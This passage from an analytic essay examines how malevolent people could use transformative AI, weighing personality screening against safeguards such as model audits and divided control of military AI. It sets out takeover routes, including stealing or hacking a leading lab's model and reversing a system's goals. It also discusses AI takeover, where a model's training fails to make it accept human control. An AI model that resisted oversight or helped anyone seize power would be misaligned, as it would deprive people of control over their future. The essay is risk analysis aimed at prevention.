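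A pass is more informative, because only 5 of the 860 people who pass are malevolent (0.6 per cent). But this depends on the test catching people who lie. If they lie well enough to reduce its sensitivity to 30 per cent, the test clears 35 malevolent people, including the most dangerous candidates. They then make up 3.9 per cent of those who pass, not much less than the original 5 per cent.

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what happens after a positive result. A company with many qualified applicants for a sensitive post could reasonably investigate everyone the test flags. Barring people from elections on the same evidence would exclude about two innocent candidates for each malevolent one, and would take the choice from the voters. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that it may be unfair to judge people by dispositions they can't change instead of by their conduct.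 Governments could abuse such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths, much as Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents as mentally ill and confined them to hospitals.

Detection also achieves little unless people act on it. Senior communists heard Lenin's warning about Stalin in 1924 but kept Stalin in his post. Althaus and Baumann reply that accusations against a politician sound like slander, while a test that everyone trusted would make the danger common knowledge. Few tests have had that much public trust, and a politician's supporters would have a motive to dispute the result.

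Time may be the most serious obstacle. According to a note in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most existing measures of malevolent traits are almost useless for screening, a manipulation-proof one probably can't be developed soon enough, and most AI companies and the American government would probably reject it anyway. The note suggests the more modest step of screening the people whose ratings help train AI models. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against dark traits, which would take decades to affect who governs, and screening the first people whose brains are copied into computers, though such copying is not yet possible.

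### Limiting what anyone can do

The alternative is to prevent anyone, whatever their character, from using AI to take power. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to AI models' inner workings and training data so that they can check for hidden loyalties. Developers should train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and should share powerful capabilities with legislators, auditors and many of their own staff. Governments should divide control of military AI so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup, and should use AI from several independent companies to develop it.

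These measures don't depend on diagnosing anyone, so they would stop both a sadist who had passed every personality test and a decent person whom power had corrupted after the test. People can support them without accusing a rival of being a psychopath, and even ambitious leaders have a reason to agree to them, since most of them would lose if someone else took over.

A determined leader could still try to remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, take more than one person to remove. It also expects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, even safeguards that a determined person could overcome would prevent many attempts.

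However, the plotters whom safeguards fail to deter may be more likely to be malevolent. For example, if two of ten potential plotters are malevolent, and safeguards deter one of those two and six of the other eight, attempts fall from ten to three, but the malevolent share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The safeguards are still worth having because they halve the number of malevolent attempts, but that is a smaller reduction than the 70 per cent fall in attempts overall.

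The technical rules are also hard to write. A model can't easily distinguish a plot from ordinary lobbying in a single conversation, and someone looking for flaws in a computer system may want to fix or exploit them. Forethought therefore wants companies to review patterns of use over time. Overcautious rules would make AI less useful and give a would-be dictator a good excuse to abolish the rules.

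The main objection to this approach is that some people would still hold power, because someone must appoint the auditors, write the rules for the models and decide when an emergency justifies an exception. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by executives harder and a coup by officials easier. Dividing authority among ten people also achieves little if one of them can dismiss the other nine.

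Character therefore still matters in posts where a single decision could undo the safeguards. Background checks and confidential reports from subordinates make most sense there, because such posts are few and candidates for them can expect close scrutiny. For everyone else, limiting power is a better use of effort, because it reduces *c* without anyone having to judge character, whereas screening reduces *m* only to the extent that it catches good liars.

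80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating, but rates risks from malevolent actors only "sometimes recommended". It gives the lower rating because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on malevolence than on its top problems, though it thinks such work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future. The ratings are career advice, so they reflect what people can usefully do as well as how large the danger is. Even on power concentration, 80,000 Hours advises most people for now to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power.

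## How much worse would the outcome be in malevolent hands?

An ordinary ruler in control of transformative AI could also accidentally cause human extinction, start a war or refuse to give up power. How much worse a malevolent ruler would be depends on how the catastrophe happens. For example, a tyrant who wants living subjects might be less likely to cause extinction than a careless democratic leader.

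### What would have to happen

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, separates direct harm from conflict. For direct harm, someone must build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as versatile as a human, and it must come to value punishment, destruction or death for its own sake. The simplest way for this to happen is for a person who already has such values to give them to the system. That person might run a laboratory that builds an AGI, either by competing seriously from the start or by stealing what it needs from the leader. This route works only if no rival AI immediately overpowers the new system. Or the person might take over the leading laboratory's system as a key employee, an official with power over the company or a hacker.

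Milder cruelty could lead to the same result. The AI might extrapolate its master's values into something worse, or an error in training might distort them. An attacker might also reverse the goals of a benevolent system, so that it pursued what its makers wanted to prevent.

For conflict, Buhler uses the same list but replaces the wish to harm with a preference for conflict, such as spite or a refusal to forgive. Buhler gives no probabilities. Many of the conditions are alternatives, so blocking one leaves the others open. For example, better computer security would stop thieves and hackers but not a chief executive.

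### Careless development

Buhler's list covers only AIs that come to value harm or conflict, so it leaves out reckless developers who release misaligned systems. Their recklessness raises the risk of extinction and the risk that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. It adds less to suffering risk, because a system indifferent to people has little reason to keep them suffering.

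A failed attempt to build a cruel AI could still cause enormous suffering if the error in the AI's values were small, because suffering is easier to produce than a flourishing civilisation. A similar error in benevolent values might lose most of what would have made the future good.

Malevolence probably makes only a modest difference to accidents, because competition pushes decent developers to cut the same corners.

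### Threats and war

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks war as the biggest threat from human misuse of AI, rating it high in severity and moderate in plausibility. The report rates lasting worldwide totalitarianism moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility, partly because totalitarian states are rare.

The ranking is weak evidence. Martin scored each scenario from 1 to 10 for its likelihood and for its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, relying on "initial intuition and judgement". The scenarios build on a 2019 survey of researchers, whose median confidence in their estimates was 2 out of 7. The scores measure the loss of humanity's potential, so someone concerned mainly with suffering might rank the scenarios differently.

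The ranking also doesn't show how much malevolence adds. The causes of war that Martin lists include new weapons, automated systems that misjudge an attack, and the belief that whoever leads in AI will win everything. These could draw leaders of average character into war.

Character matters more in bargaining. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies would usually do better by agreeing on roughly the division that a war would produce. But a side that expects the other to break an agreement has little reason to make one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that people believe the threats of fanatics and malevolent leaders more readily than their promises. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns expected further demands, and the Soviet Union invaded. Two years later, Germany attacked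 the Soviet Union in breach of their non-aggression pact.

Distrust between powers armed with advanced AI could lead to a war that kills everyone. It could also raise s-risk, because a cruel leader might threaten to torture vast numbers of beings and then carry out the threat to make the next one credible. However, a cynical leader who wants only power may compromise more easily than a fanatic, who might refuse to divide a territory they consider sacred.

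### Rule without end

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion returned after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. A ruler who never aged, or who lived on as a digital copy, would need no successor and could use surveillance and automated forces to prevent revolt. Even a mortal ruler could leave behind AIs that enforced the same values, with exact copies to replace any that failed.

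Stronger countries might not intervene against a cruel regime, especially if advanced technology generally favours defence. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics who controlled just 1 per cent of the reachable universe could cause astronomical suffering. A malevolent ruler could therefore create an s-risk without conquering the world, although a regime confined to that 1 per cent would leave most of humanity's potential intact.

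Ordinary rulers could also create a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even without torture. But people who doubt their own judgement have a reason to let later generations change course, and narcissists, who doubt themselves less, have less reason to do so.

The effect on extinction is harder to judge. A single world ruler has no rival to fight, and someone who wants admirers, servants or victims has to keep some people alive. This could lower the risk of extinction while raising s-risk. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of notes by Tom Davidson of Forethought. One argued that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a Hitler without that constraint might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity. Another replied that most human desires beyond physical needs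 involve other people, whether to be loved or feared by them. The first reader answered that AIs could become more attractive companions than humans. A tyrant's wish for subjects therefore might not prevent extinction, and even if it did, it would protect only as many people as the tyrant wanted.

### Deliberate cruelty

A ruler's character should matter most when the harm comes from cruelty, because few ordinary rulers would create vast suffering for its own sake. Althaus argues that the more power technology gives people, the more the world will reflect what they want for its own sake. Advanced technology could remove the suffering that nobody wants, such as much of that caused by disease and famine. It would also let a sadist create suffering on purpose, so cruelty is mainly an s-risk.

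The wish to punish could have the same effect as sadism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. One statement in the survey was that, if hell did not exist, it should be created to make all evil people suffer extremely for ever. Respondents counted as consistent supporters only if they agreed, chose "forever" as how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved such pain. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

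Someone clicking at random would meet all three conditions only about 4 per cent of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the comparison between countries is unreliable. The sample averages about 180 people per country, so the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points even if the respondents were representative, which people recruited online are not. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani participants passed the checks. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions, so many of those who agreed may not have meant it literally.

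Support for creating hell correlated at only 0.25 with sadism, so many supporters may simply believe that evil people deserve to suffer. That belief could still be disastrous in a ruler who thought most of humanity was evil.

Agreeing with a statement is also very different from building a hell. The questions were abstract, and answering them took no effort. Believers who think that only God may judge would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. The essay argues that powerful AI could make the act almost as easy as the answer, since a ruler would only have to say what should happen. That worry is reasonable for a single irreversible order, but if the ruler had to keep choosing the punishment, doubts and objections would have more time to take effect.

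### Would aligned AI help?

Intent alignment offers no protection if the person in charge wants others to suffer. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could rearrange the world to achieve any specific goal, so an organisation that could align one would also choose its goal. Better alignment would therefore make accidental extinction less likely but a cruel person in charge more dangerous.

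One proposed remedy is to have AI follow a person's idealised wishes instead of their present ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested asking what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. A related proposal, the long reflection, would have humanity deliberate about its values before doing anything irreversible.

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that some malevolent and fanatical values would survive such reflection. Some people with malevolent traits regard empathy as a weakness, so becoming more like the person they wish to be could mean becoming crueller. A fanatic might wish to be more devout and treat every doubt as a temptation. Knowledge may be more likely to change fanatics, because their hatred often depends on factual beliefs about God, race or history, whereas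 someone who enjoys another person's pain need not be mistaken about any fact.

Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to consider the rest of the world's wishes. But terrorists without that wisdom could steal the technology from people who have it, as in some of Buhler's routes. An AI with its own principles might refuse cruel orders regardless of its master's idealised wishes, but only if decent people had chosen those principles.

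Many people disown their cruel urges. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky begins his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler but insists he never wants to act on it. Althaus acknowledges that some people with strong malevolent traits would get rid of their urges if they could, but does not know how many. Idealisation could help these people a great deal, whereas an AI that immediately obeyed every order might carry out one given in a moment of rage. But people who are ashamed of their cruelty may be less likely to seize power.

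### Selfishness and indifference

Most rulers probably care more about comfort, status and safety than about anyone's pain. Althaus thinks altruists could often bargain with them. For example, a selfish ruler might agree, in return for resources, to train AIs in a slightly less efficient way that caused much less suffering. A sadist would demand much more, because the suffering would be part of the goal.

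Even if a bargain is possible, the parties might not make it. Animals have nothing to offer in return for better treatment, and factory farming causes immense suffering even though few people who profit from it want animals to suffer. Althaus hopes that technology will make it easier to be kind. In a discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a critic replied that technology also made factory farming possible, and that painful stimuli might be the most effective way to align AIs. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to expect technology to improve people's morals, but still worried more about deliberate cruelty.

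This question is one of the main cruxes for s-risk. Suffering that is only a by-product stops once the activity causing it no longer serves a purpose, whereas a sadist may want as much suffering as possible. But indifferent people are far more common. If they were thirty times as likely as sadists to control advanced AI, a sadist would have to cause more than thirty times as much suffering on average for cruelty to be the larger source. That is possible, but no evidence settles it. If indifference causes most of the suffering, replacing a malevolent ruler with an ordinary one would help much less.

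### A human or an AI in charge

Much AI safety research aims to stop AI from seizing power for itself. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a revised version of the notes, Davidson asks whether such a takeover would be worse than a human using AI to seize power. Davidson first compares the average character of AIs and humans. Current AI models seem kinder and more patient than most people, because developers reward them for such behaviour, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans.

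But few humans or AIs would seize power, so we should compare the ones that would, rather than the average human and the average AI. If an AI took over, its training would have failed. Davidson thinks the main failure would be in teaching it to accept human control, so it might still have fairly good values. A human who took over would be more likely than most people to have dark traits, and humans are more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge. Some of the ruler's cruelty might end once their power was secure, because they would have less to gain by hurting others. Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but acknowledges that future AIs may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

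Critics disputed the optimism about AI. One pointed out that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals their developers never intended, and argued that an AI with unpredictable goals is much more likely than a human to cause extinction. Another argued that AIs facing the same incentives as humans might behave much like humans. A former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that several people who had considered the question expected human takeover to be better on average.

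The two sides weigh catastrophes differently. Extinction rules out recovery, so it is worse than a tyranny that might one day fall. But if AI makes the tyranny permanent, that rules out recovery too, and a sadist's permanent rule could be worse than extinction. Davidson's comparison also covers everyone who might seize power, including reluctant or merely ambitious people, so it does not isolate the effect of malevolence.

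### What an estimate requires

Suppose that someone has gained control of transformative AI. Let *q* be the chance that this person is malevolent, and *R* the number of times likelier a catastrophe then becomes. If the chance of catastrophe under anyone else is *h*, the overall chance is

*(1 − q)h + qRh = h(1 + q(R − 1))*

If malevolence made no difference, the chance would be *h*. The share of the risk attributable to malevolence is therefore

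*q(R − 1) / (1 + q(R − 1))*

In the notation of the earlier formula, *q* is *m* and *R* is *h₁*/*h₂*. The illustrative figures used there give an *R* of 2.5 and an attributable share of about 23 per cent.

A low value for *q* is 3 per cent, a rough estimate of the share of dark-factor survey respondents who gave concerning answers. If such people are three times as likely as others to reach power, *q* rises to 8.5 per cent.

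| Chance that the controller is malevolent (*q*) | Share if *R* = 3 | Share if *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 21% |
| 8.5% | 15% | 43% |

All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured *R*. Its maximum depends on how dangerous an ordinary controller would be. If an ordinary controller had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, *R* could not exceed 5, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

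*R* must also include only the increase in risk caused by malevolence itself. Malevolent people may gain control mainly where courts are weak and engineers are afraid to speak, and anyone in charge there would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. If catastrophes were six times as common under malevolent controllers, but those conditions alone would double the risk, the causal *R* would be only 3.

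Each kind of catastrophe needs its own *R*. If tyrants' desire for subjects halved the risk of extinction, *R* would be 0.5. With *q* at 8.5 per cent, malevolence would then lower the overall extinction risk by about 4 per cent. For deliberate mass cruelty, *R* could be in the hundreds because ordinary rulers would hardly ever choose it. Malevolence would then account for most of that risk, even if the risk were very small.

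For s-risks, an estimate also has to include severity. Suppose a malevolent controller made a suffering catastrophe three times as likely and, if it happened, ten times as bad. The expected suffering would then be thirty times as great. If *q* is 3 per cent, malevolence would account for about 6 per cent of the probability of such a catastrophe but about 47 per cent of the expected suffering.
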